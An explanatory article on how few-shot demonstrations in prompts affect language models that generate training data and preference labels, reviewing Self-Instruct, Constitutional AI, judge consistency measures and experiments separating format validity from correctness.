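# Few-shot demonstrations in prompts for language models that generate training data and labels

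## How language models produce training data, and what a demonstration adds

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. To make it answer questions or follow instructions, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Language models now write many of these examples. The model that writes them is called the teacher and the model that learns from them is called the student, though one model can be both. Supervision means whatever the student learns from, such as a target answer, a score, or a judgement that one response is better than another.

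A developer steers the teacher with a prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. The prompt usually states an instruction and often adds a few demonstrations before the real input. A demonstration is a worked example, normally an input together with the output the developer wants for it. Developers add demonstrations in the hope that thousands of outputs will come in one format and agree with one another. However, an output in the right format can still be false, consistent labels can be worthless, and even correct data may not improve the student.

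Three kinds of generated supervision matter here. In the simplest, the teacher model writes questions and answers, and the student model learns to give the answers. The teacher can also label existing text, for example by scoring an essay or recording which of two responses is better. A record of the better response is called a preference label, and developers use it to train the student directly or to train a reward model, which scores the student's responses during training. The third kind is reasoning or revisions. In STaR, described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), a model writes out reasoning for problems with known answers, keeps the reasoning that reaches the right answer and trains on it. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses.

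### From prompt to student

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline simple enough to follow from end to end. The teacher and the student were both GPT-3, a base model, meaning that OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

1. Write the prompt. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand. For each call to the model, a program drew eight instructions from the pool as demonstrations, six by people and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier.
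2. Sample outputs. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions. A second prompt, with 31 demonstrations, had it decide whether each new task was a classification task, and a third had it write an input and an output for the task.
3. Parse the outputs. A program cuts the raw text into its fields: instruction, input, output.
4. Discard the invalid ones. Rules removed instructions that were too long or too short, and outputs that merely repeated the input.
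5. Filter the rest. A new instruction entered the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction stayed below a threshold. Duplicates went, and so did items that gave the same input two different outputs.
6. Train the student. GPT-3 learned to produce each output from its instruction and input. The researchers varied the layout, with and without a heading such as "Task:", so that the student would not depend on one template.

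In the second step, when GPT-3 wrote the input before the label, its inputs leaned towards one label. For example, in a task about detecting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, the researchers therefore had it choose the label first and then write an input to match.

Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 input-output pairs. One author checked a random sample of 200 items and found that 92% described a valid task, 58% had a correct and acceptable output, and 54% were sound in every field. Most of the faulty items still had the right format or were partly correct. Despite these errors, training on the data raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

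Data with so many errors probably helped so much partly because the model started out weak. The original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop when it should have, so it had a lot to gain from learning what a response looks like. A current model that already follows instructions has less to gain from this. The improvement also came from the pipeline as a whole, and the comparison does not isolate how much the demonstrations contributed.

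Pipelines from 2026 keep this basic structure but add more intermediate steps. Van Duijn and colleagues list the usual ones: format checks, removal of near-duplicates, removal of text that a reference model finds improbable, and scoring by a judge model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which generators and verifiers work over several rounds while gates keep or drop each output. If the teacher model cannot solve a task in one attempt, the developers split the task or strengthen the teacher, because they regard such tasks as a source of biased data.

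### What two demonstrations specify

Suppose a developer wants arithmetic problems for a training set. A zero-shot prompt, one without demonstrations, might read:

```
Write an arithmetic word problem on the topic, with its answer.

Topic: gardening
```

A few-shot prompt for the same task adds two demonstrations:

```
Write an arithmetic word problem on the topic, with its answer.

Topic: bakery
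Question: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each. How many rolls are there?
Answer: 24

Topic: library
Question: Mina borrows 15 books and returns 7. How many does she still have?
Answer: 8

Topic: gardening
Question:
```

The instruction doesn't specify whether the teacher should show its working, whether the answer should be written as "24", "24 rolls" or "twenty-four", or how a program will find the answer in the text. The demonstrations specify all three. Both demonstration problems also take a single step and use only whole numbers below 30, which the developer may not have meant as requirements. A teacher that copies these features too will produce an easy, narrow dataset. Neither prompt ensures that the answers are correct, and a wrong answer of "25" would parse as well as the correct "24".

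A longer instruction could state most of these requirements outright, so a fair test compares demonstrations with careful instructions, not vague ones. Developers can also enforce a format with constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) so that the output fits a given schema. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its current Claude models, still ranks examples among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It advises developers to vary them so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. For fixed schemas, it recommends a structured-output feature instead, and according to the guide, newer models can reliably match complex schemas when told to. Because this is a developer's advice about its own products, it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

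In the notation of Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, a demonstration is a pair of a query and its answer, (qᵢ, aᵢ), and a few-shot prompt is the string q₁a₁ … qₖaₖq\*, where q\* is the real query. Leaving the instruction aside, the teacher samples an answer a\* from

P_teacher(a | q₁a₁ … qₖaₖq\*).

The teacher's weights do not change. Its behaviour changes only because its input has changed, an effect known as in-context learning. The student then trains on the pair (q\*, a\*) by minimising

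−log P_student(a\* | q\*).

The demonstrations appear in the first expression but not the second. Any pattern they caused in the generated data, intended or not, becomes part of the student's training target.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, made few-shot prompting widespread. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as its input could hold, typically 10 to 100. They credited the idea to 2019 work on an earlier model, GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. They wanted to spare developers the thousands of labelled examples that each new task then required, not to generate training data. But they did notice that a request can leave the format of the output unclear. Even a person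 asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may be unsure what the table should contain.

### Valid, consistent, correct, useful

Format validity is the share of outputs that a program can parse as the required structure. It is easy to measure, but also easy to read too much into. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from documents into JSON, a notation of named fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the format check on 99.3% of records, but 79.8% of its field values matched the reference exactly. Exact matching is harsh because it counts "United States" as an error where the reference has "American". With partial credit for shared words, the figure rises to 86.9%, still below the format pass rate. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, compares two ways of requesting calls to software tools. Both gave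 100% valid output, but they differed by 43.5 percentage points in how often the call was correct when executed.

Consistency has two meanings. Consistency over repeated samples is how far a model gives the same output when it receives the same prompt again. Order consistency applies to judges that compare two responses. It is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the same response, or again declares a tie, after the responses swap places. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists the two separately, as repetition stability and position consistency, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also uses the name position consistency. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave judges pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 had an order consistency of 65.0% and Claude-v1 had 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first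 in three cases out of four.

Human agreement is the share of a model's labels that match labels given by people. Two hypothetical judges show why the other measures cannot replace it. One answers "tie" to every pair of responses, and the other always answers "first". In this example, people compared the same 100 pairs, called 20 of them ties, and preferred the first response in 40 and the second in 40.

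| Measure | Always "tie" | Always "first" |
|---|---|---|
| Format validity | 100% | 100% |
| Consistency over repeated samples | 100% | 100% |
| Order consistency | 100% | 0% |
| Human agreement | 20% | 40% |

The judge that always answers "tie" scores perfectly on three measures, but a reward model can learn nothing from its labels because they contain no information about the responses. A common way to train on a tie is to minimise −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), where d is the difference between the two responses' scores and σ is the logistic function. This loss is smallest at d = 0, so the reward model minimises it by giving every response the same score.

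A standard fix for order bias is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, as Zheng and colleagues did. With the other toy judge, which always answers "first", this turns every pair into a tie. Order consistency rises from 0% to 100%, but the labels still don't show which answer is better. After demonstrations made GPT-4 more consistent, Zheng and colleagues warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

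Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) generalize the argument in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They define S as the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and R as the probability that it changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. They prove that every combination of S and R is possible, so S alone places no limit on R. They tested seven real judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits should change the verdict. At an average S of 0.945, R was 0.319. The judges' verdicts were far from constant, but they stayed the same after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed them.

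In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. All of their outputs parsed, and one or two scorings per essay were enough for a stable result. But on Brazilian exam essays, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

Agreement with people is an imperfect measure of a model's judgments, partly because people disagree with one another. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed among themselves. A model can also agree with people for poor reasons. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface form, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in the same benchmark.

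Diversity is how much the items of a dataset differ. Researchers often measure it by the average similarity of the items' embeddings, which are numerical vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. Lower similarity means more diversity. This measure can miss repetition that matters, such as the same pattern of reasoning in many different stories. Diversity also conflicts with the purpose of demonstrations, which is to make outputs consistent. Consistency is useful when a model judges, because it should treat similar cases alike, but a model that writes training questions wastes output when the questions are similar. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) lists near-duplicates among the risks of few-shot prompts.

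Generated data is useful to the extent that it improves the student model trained on it. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (2024) measures this by having each teacher write 10,000 training items, training a student based on Llama-3.1-8B on them, and giving the student standard tests in mathematics, code or instruction following. The student's score is its gain as a share of the gain that Meta, the model's developer, achieved with its own full training process. More correct data is not always more useful. GPT-3 improved when trained on data that was often wrong, and van Duijn and colleagues describe small students that learn less from a frontier model's elaborate reasoning than from a weaker teacher's shorter reasoning.

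Different kinds of evidence therefore support different conclusions about demonstrations. A developer's report on a pipeline establishes that a team used demonstrations and obtained a working model, but it can establish what the demonstrations contributed only if the team also ran the pipeline without them. Prompt experiments make that comparison by changing the demonstrations while holding the model and inputs fixed, but they measure only the outputs. Theory can explain why demonstrations change an output and predict which of their features matter, and those predictions still need testing on actual models. Comparing outputs with human labels helps assess correctness, as far as people agree on what is correct. Only a training experiment measures the effect on the student model, and attributing that effect to the demonstrations requires training students on datasets that differ only in the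 demonstrations used to generate them. Each change to the prompt then requires a new dataset and a new training run, so developers rely on checks of the data itself, which take less work but which van Duijn and colleagues call "only proxies for usefulness".

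## What published training pipelines report

Developers who publish a training pipeline sometimes explain why its prompts contain demonstrations. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without having people label any answers as harmful. They gave a model that already followed instructions prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. After the model answered, they used one fixed request to ask it to criticise its answer under one of 16 written principles, and another to ask it to rewrite the answer. The model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or the reverse. The researchers fixed this by adding example critiques and revisions to the prompt, all in the same format.

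If the model writes a critique when asked for a revision, it spoils the training data. The critique would still parse, and because the student learns to give whatever the model wrote after the revision request, it would learn to answer users with critiques.

### Where Constitutional AI used demonstrations

The prompt for critiques and revisions contains five demonstrations, each with labelled fields for the critique request, critique, revision request and revision. Four concern harm, and the fifth, which the researchers added for diversity, corrects overconfident claims about general relativity. In two of the five, the critique finds nothing wrong and the revision repeats the original answer word for word. These two show the model that it can leave a good answer unchanged, although the accompanying request is only to remove harmful content.

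The demonstrations therefore convey both a layout and judgements about content, and Bai and colleagues count them and the principles as part of the human supervision. One demonstration follows the format perfectly, but its critique includes the claim that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned".

The researchers also needed more provocative prompts than the 42,496 that people had written, so they generated another 140,335, about three quarters of the total, by few-shot prompting a base model. They don't say why they used demonstrations, but a base model only continues text, so showing it a few sample prompts is an obvious way to get another. They sampled four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt and trained the student on the revisions from every round.

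Demonstrations appeared again in the prompts for preference labels. A base model read a conversation, a principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". Instead of sampling a verdict, the researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to the two options and computed

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The reward model then trained on p itself, so a value of 0.6 counted as a weak preference for the first response. Each demonstration had the same layout as the real comparison, with its own randomly drawn principle. The layout probably matters for calculating p. If the labeling model puts most of its probability on some other continuation, such as a sentence of discussion, the probabilities of the two option letters are tiny and their ratio may mean little. Demonstrations that end in an option letter should shift probability onto the two letters, but the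 researchers report no measurement of this.

In a variant, the prompt gave an instruction-tuned model six demonstrations with handwritten reasoning, and the model reasoned before choosing. It usually named a winner in its reasoning, which the demonstrations may have encouraged, since all six do the same. Naming a winner pushed p close to 0 or 1 and made the labels overconfident. The researchers got better results when they forced p to stay between 0.4 and 0.6.

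### Self-Instruct's demonstrations and its quality check

Constitutional AI used demonstrations mainly to make outputs similar, whereas Self-Instruct needed them to elicit varied tasks. To increase variety, Wang and colleagues included two instructions generated by GPT-3 among the eight in each prompt for generating new tasks. Their prompt for recognising classification tasks contained 31 demonstrations, of which 12 were classification tasks and 19 were not.

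The hardest step was writing an input and output for each new instruction. GPT-3 had to identify what the task required, invent a suitable input and then solve the task. The researchers used demonstrations at this step because they found that GPT-3 could complete it "to a large extent" when the prompt contained complete worked examples of other tasks. They give no figure for its performance without demonstrations.

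The near-duplicate filter used ROUGE-L, which scores two instructions by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The filter rejected any new instruction that scored 0.7 or more against an existing one. For example, "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the mountains" share five of their six words in order and score 0.83, so the filter would reject the second. "Compose some verses on the ocean" asks for nearly the same thing as the first but shares only "the" with it, so it would score 0.17 and pass.

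In the quality check, 92% of instructions, 79% of inputs and 58% of outputs were sound. GPT-3 was thus much better at writing plausible tasks than at solving them, even though its prompts contained correct solutions to other tasks.

Two further experiments help separate how much the format of the training examples matters from how much their correctness matters. In the first, researchers trained GPT-3 on subsets of the data, from the 175 handwritten tasks alone up to the full set. On the benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks, the gain levelled off after several hundred instructions, which fits the explanation that GPT-3 mostly needed to learn what a response looks like. On 252 new instructions modelled on what users ask for, people's ratings kept improving until the training set reached about 16,000 instructions. The handwritten tasks were therefore more useful as demonstrations for generating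 data than as the whole training set.

In the second experiment, a stronger model, InstructGPT, rewrote all the outputs while the instructions and inputs stayed the same. The student trained on the new outputs did 10% better in the human ratings, even though most of the original outputs already had the right format.

According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the Alpaca project soon reused the method with a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the teacher. The same paper adds a list of topics, with duplicates removed, and prompts the teacher for instructions of a given type on a given topic, so variety depends less on which demonstrations are in the prompt.

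### One formatting example, fed back into the prompt

Lee, Pujara and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators*, used a single demonstration. They wanted one method for many question-answering tasks, including tasks whose labels mean nothing on their own. A developer can ask a model for a positive film review, but asking it for "a yes" makes no sense. Their prompt therefore contained a general instruction and one complete item in JSON. For a yes-or-no task, the item might look like this:

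```
{
  "Options": ["yes", "no"],
  "Answer": "yes",
  "Question": "Can a frog breathe through its skin?"
}
```

The answer comes before the question so that the model writes a question to fit the answer, much as labels came first in Self-Instruct. But in multiple-choice tasks, where the options change from item to item, the question comes first.

The teacher, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote five new items at a time in the format of the example but with different content. A program discarded duplicates and anything that did not parse as JSON. (Constrained decoding could have prevented the malformed items instead.) Since a single fixed example might make the dataset narrow, the researchers took the next prompt's example from the new items. They compared four ways of choosing it:

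- random: any of the new items;
- contrastive: the item least similar to the current example, as measured by embeddings;
- similar: the item most similar to it;
- tree: every new item in turn, so that the process branches.

The students were copies of RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019. For each task, one student trained on the existing human-written dataset and others trained on the same number of generated items. All were tested on the human-written dataset's test set. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the ten tasks.

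| Task | Training items | Human data | Generated, contrastive | Generated, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,500 | 68.2 | 41.6 | 48.5 |
| BoolQ, with passage | 9,427 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| CREAK | 10,176 | 81.2 | 67.9 | 72.7 |
| BioASQ | 670 | 87.1 | 67.1 | 85.7 |
| PubMedQA | 450 | 55.2 | 59.2 | 61.6 |

Students trained on human data scored higher than those trained on tree-generated data on all six tasks with more than 3,000 training items. On the four smaller tasks, students trained on tree-generated data scored higher on three and 1.4 points lower on the other. One of those three results, on WinoGrande, means little because every student scored between 51% and 53%, barely better than guessing between the two options.

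Generated data did better when the student was tested on a different dataset from the one that had supplied its human training data or the example that started the generation. In these tests, the tree method beat human data in eight of ten dataset pairings. The largest gain was from 67.1% to 81.4%, between two biomedical datasets. Human datasets probably have quirks that help a student only on their own tests.

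These results also show that the choice of demonstration can affect the student. All four methods used one example at a time, in the same format, and produced datasets of the same size, but on BioASQ the tree method's student scored 18.6 points higher than the contrastive method's. Lee and colleagues attribute such gaps to drift, in which the content moves away from the original example as generated items replace it. On RiddleSense, a set of riddles, adding later generated items sometimes lowered accuracy under the random and contrastive methods, while accuracy rose steadily under the other two.

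The researchers did not study how the choice of the first example affects the data or run a version without an example. They also tried several open models available at the time, which had trouble writing valid JSON even with the example in the prompt.

### Written rules and tagged fields in 2026

Newer pipelines rely more on written rules and explicit field markers, but some keep a demonstration for critique and revision, the step that confused the model in Constitutional AI. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model answers the user with a full list of principles in its prompt, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. An instruction alone sets the rating format, which is two dashes followed by the rating. If any rating falls below 3, another prompt asks for a critique and a revision together. This prompt includes one demonstration to encourage the model to reason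 about the failed principles first, then write the critique, then revise. The researchers consider this order crucial because the critique can influence the revision only if it comes first.

The demonstration stays the same when the principles change. In Constitutional AI, the demonstrations also showed what counts as harm, but here the written principles define it.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of the revised answers raised its average score for following the principles from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, with no principles in the prompt. GPT-4.1 assigned the scores, using scored examples in its prompt. However, the critique procedure could give worse results with the trained model than with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The researchers suspect that the trained model had learned the structure of a good answer and mentioned principles by name, so its self-ratings missed real violations.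 If so, the same habit may also have raised the scores GPT-4.1 gave it.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to carry out the whole procedure in one pass. GPT-4.1 writes most of the training material, replacing the numerical ratings with brief reasoning that ends in KEEP or REVISE. A program then converts the outputs into a uniform format with tags that mark parts such as the critique.

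The student first learns this format by imitation. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a rule-based reward favours responses that keep the tags, and a judge model compares the student's drafts and revisions. After training, the student produces the format without a demonstration. Bell and colleagues report that a judge model preferred the trained student's answers to those from the prompted version of the procedure in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons, depending on the model. That gain reflects the training as a whole, so it does not show whether tags work better than demonstrations.

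### How common demonstrations are

A few published pipelines cannot show how often developers use demonstrations. For *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts from public Python code on GitHub and had GPT-4.1 label the techniques in them. Of all technique uses, over 45% gave the model a role, such as "expert doctor", 12.9% requested structured output, and 3.34% provided sample outputs without inputs. The researchers counted demonstrations with both an input and an output as a separate technique, but they do not state its share in the text.

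GPT-4.1 also split the prompts into blocks, 6.85 per prompt on average, and assigned each block a type. Blocks of examples are not among the ten most common types, and the tenth accounts for 2.9% of blocks. There are therefore at most about 0.2 example blocks per prompt, so at most roughly one prompt in five contains one. Blocks that state a format requirement in words are over three times as common, at 9.7%.

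This limit is approximate. GPT-4.1 labeled the block type correctly about 90% of the time, and it may have given another label to demonstrations written as earlier chat messages. The collection also covers software of every kind, and developers who generate training data may use demonstrations much more often.

### Comparisons that developers ran

Bai and colleagues tested several parts of their pipeline. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision gave worse results in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones. Using more principles did not make the revisions less harmful. Graded preference labels worked much better than all-or-nothing labels when the model did not reason first. But they do not report a test without demonstrations, or how often the model mixed up critiques and revisions before or after the fix.

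The other reports also don't measure the effect of the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data and the quality of the answers, Lee and colleagues varied which example the teacher saw, and Bell and colleagues compared answers before and after revision. None of them removed the demonstrations while keeping everything else fixed. A clearer request or a tag around each part might have fixed the mix-up in Constitutional AI equally well. A later training experiment reused that pipeline's demonstrations, but the original report doesn't show whether they were needed.

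Published pipelines are also a biased sample, since developers seldom write up the ones that failed. Even if every successful pipeline used demonstrations, the failed ones might have used them just as often.

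## Controlled experiments on output format

Researchers can run one model on the same inputs with and without demonstrations. The results are easy to misread because scoring programs usually count an output they cannot parse as a wrong answer, so better formatting raises the score even when the model's reasoning has not improved.

### A scoring fault that looked like better reasoning

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found this confusion in widely used testing software. They tested models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. Most were instruction-tuned open models from 2024, from the Qwen2.5 (Alibaba), LLaMA 3 (Meta) and Gemma 2 (Google) families. They ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

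Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. The zero-shot prompt added nothing to this instruction, while the few-shot prompt added eight worked problems, each ending with "So the answer is" and the number.

For GSM8K, the scoring scripts in two common packages took the last number in the output instead of the boxed answer. In one case, a model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the script recorded 12. With this scoring, few-shot prompts consistently scored higher than zero-shot prompts. When the researchers changed the script to read the boxed answer, zero-shot prompts scored highest.

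The first comparison was uneven because it used the corrected scoring only for the zero-shot prompt. A follow-up comparison used it for every prompt and tested seven ways of choosing the demonstrations, such as at random or by the number of reasoning steps. In most combinations of model and selection method, few-shot accuracy was about the same as zero-shot accuracy or lower. The occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 percentage points, or two to three problems.

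The researchers tested where the apparent gain came from by replacing parts of each demonstration with "xxx" while keeping the original scoring. They masked the question first, then the question and the reasoning, then everything including the closing phrase. Scores fell at each step. Demonstrations that kept only "So the answer is" still helped, but masking that phrase too returned scores to the zero-shot level. The phrase contains no arithmetic, so it probably helped by getting models to finish on their answer, where the scoring script searched for it. The result fits older experiments in which demonstrations with random labels worked nearly as well as those with correct labels.

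LLaMA 3.1 8B scored almost the same on GSM8K with and without demonstrations, but many of its errors were on different problems. It missed 92 problems only without demonstrations, 91 only with them, and 91 in both conditions. If its answers had been used as training data, adding demonstrations would have changed which items were wrong but left about as many errors.

Small and older models were an exception. With corrected scoring throughout, LLaMA 3.2 1B and two models from 2023, LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen 7B, solved clearly more problems with demonstrations. The researchers suspect that newer models had learned the demonstrated reasoning patterns in training, whereas these models still needed to see them. Better demonstrations also helped some strong models a little. Qwen2.5-72B scored above its zero-shot result on MATH when its demonstrations were six solutions written by the larger Qwen2.5-Max.

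### Validity multiplied by accuracy

If unreadable outputs count as wrong, then

measured accuracy = V × C,

where V is format validity and C is the share of valid outputs that are correct. Suppose 80% of a teacher's outputs parse and 90% of those are correct. Measured accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. If demonstrations raise validity to 0.99 and change nothing else, measured accuracy rises to 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, although no answer has become more correct. For a training set, this means 990 usable items per thousand instead of 800, with the same 10% error rate.

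This calculation assumes that format failures are equally common on easy and hard items. Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 items are easy and 200 are hard, and that without demonstrations, 90% of the teacher's outputs parse on easy items but only 40% on hard ones, while with demonstrations 99% parse on both. The teacher gets 95% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones right, which is still 90% overall.

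| | No demonstrations, even failures | No demonstrations, failures mostly on hard items | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid items | 800 | 800 | 990 |
| Hard items among them | 160 | 80 | 198 |
| Correct items | 720 | 740 | 891 |
| Measured accuracy | 72% | 74% | 89.1% |
| Errors among valid items | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |

The dataset in the middle column has the lowest error rate, but only because it is missing 120 of the 200 hard items. Adding demonstrations restores nearly all of them and raises the error rate to 10%, even though no answer got worse. A developer who compared only the error rates would choose the dataset with fewer hard items.

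A developer can also make up for invalid outputs by sampling more. At 80% validity, about 1,240 calls produce 990 valid items. This may be cheaper than adding demonstrations, which lengthen every prompt. In *Column Type Annotation using ChatGPT* (Korini and Bizer, 2023), the prompts for labeling table columns with GPT-3.5 averaged 550 tokens without demonstrations and 2,320 with five. At those lengths and the validity rates above, each valid item would take about 690 input tokens without demonstrations and 2,340 with them. But resampling does little for items that fail nearly every time, and it doesn't help at all if the model always picks its most probable token, since the same prompt then gives the same output.

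### Annotation and extraction

Korini and Bizer also made an early count of format errors. GPT-3.5 had to choose each column's type from a list of 32. Without demonstrations, an average of 27 of its 250 answers did not match the list, compared with 12 with demonstrations. However, the few-shot prompts also contained detailed instructions that some of the zero-shot prompts lacked. This difference also inflates the reported gains in F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed and false labels), which reach 43 points over the simplest prompt. Compared with a zero-shot prompt with the same instructions, five demonstrations added 3.6 points when the model labelled whole tables and 9.9 when it labelled single columns.

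In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. The prompt stated a schema, a program checked each output against it, and the model got up to three more tries after an error message. Between 3.5% and 66.1% of attempts failed, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest failure rate because it wrapped every first attempt in Markdown code fences, which the checker rejected.

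With a few-shot prompt, the share of Haiku's attempts that failed because of these marks fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, and its overall failure rate fell from 64.9% to 50.0%. But the share with an over-long field hardly changed, from 37.8% to 36.9%. One possible reason is that a demonstration shows how an output begins and ends, but not that a field may hold at most 250 characters. A forceful instruction about format lowered the overall failure rate almost as much, to 52.4%. Verma does not conclude that either prompt works better, because the runs differed in size and did not use matched questions.

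Demonstrations can also increase format failures. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories, with zero to eight demonstrations. Their parser could read every answer from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers it could not read rose from 19.5% without demonstrations to 76.0% with five. After the researchers replaced the parser, that share never exceeded 2%.

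Their explanation for the failures does not fit their code. They say the first parser missed labels inside longer sentences, but the version they publish searches the whole output for a label and would have found them. Their example of a rejected answer also exceeds their 20-token limit. The two parsers did give different results, but the cause is unknown.

| Model | What counted as a failure | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
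|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | Answer not on the list | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Output breaks the schema | 64.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No readable label | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first parser | No readable label | 19.5% | 40.0–76.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, second parser | No readable label | 0% | 0–2.0% |

In the same experiment, a single demonstration raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.53 to 0.86, but with eight it fell back to 0.55. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the rise to format but give no failure rate for this model, so V and C cannot be separated. (Their summary table gives the model an average of 0.681, while their main results average 0.748.) For Llama 3.3 70B, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.64 with two demonstrations, even though the second parser was used and no answers were unreadable, so format errors cannot explain that fall.

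Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) also report only accuracy in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o-mini 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations on six question sets. Average accuracy was 74.5% without demonstrations and between 76.9% and 77.8% with them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, however, accuracy fell from 90.0% to about 88%. Their significance tests compared the best prompt on each set with the second best, so they do not establish whether demonstrations work better than a zero-shot prompt.

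Other changes can fix format without demonstrations. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a parser that expected clean JSON could read only 3 of 20 outputs from Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the others had JSON embedded in formatted text, had plain prose or were cut off, but a more tolerant parser read all 20. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues used a fuller zero-shot prompt, with added labelling rules, a strict schema and a final self-check. It raised the same model's F1 from 0 to 52.8 on a task that involved labelling messages between patients and clinicians. They attribute the original score of 0 to a failure to understand the task, so format may account for little of this gain.

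### Validity and model size

Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, had seven small models extract facts from about a hundred clinical notes as JSON, XML or YAML. The text gives the number of notes as 105, but the counts in the table add up to 107, which also fits the percentages. On average, 80.9% of outputs parsed for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, 82.6% for those with 8 billion and 90.3% for those with 14 billion.

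The breadth of the request affected whether outputs parsed more than the length of the note did. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to extract everything of medical interest, 59.8% of its JSON outputs parsed, compared with 97.8% when it was asked for one category, such as medications. Outputs for longer notes failed slightly more often, and physicians' notes full of laboratory values were particularly prone to failures. This is some evidence that format failures concentrate on difficult inputs, although the link with length was weak.

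In *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026), four models turned questions about software code into JSON that followed a fixed schema, with up to three tries. A program then converted the JSON into a database query. Each model did 20 tasks three times, for a total of 60 trials. The last column of the table is the second column divided by the first.

| Model | Valid | Correct | Correct among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
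| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 35.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 35.0% | 65.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score in the last column, above a model nearly nine times its size. This is probably because its valid outputs came mainly from the easier tasks, as in the middle column of the earlier calculation, rather than because it is better at the task. With only 20 distinct tasks, chance may also have contributed.

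Neither Neveditsin and colleagues nor Narasimhan tested demonstrations. Their figures show only how much room for improvement each model had. The two large models in the table already had 100% validity, so demonstrations could not have raised it.

### What developers say about reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they give a final answer. In its January 2025 report on one such model, R1, DeepSeek wrote that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance. The company advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without demonstrations.

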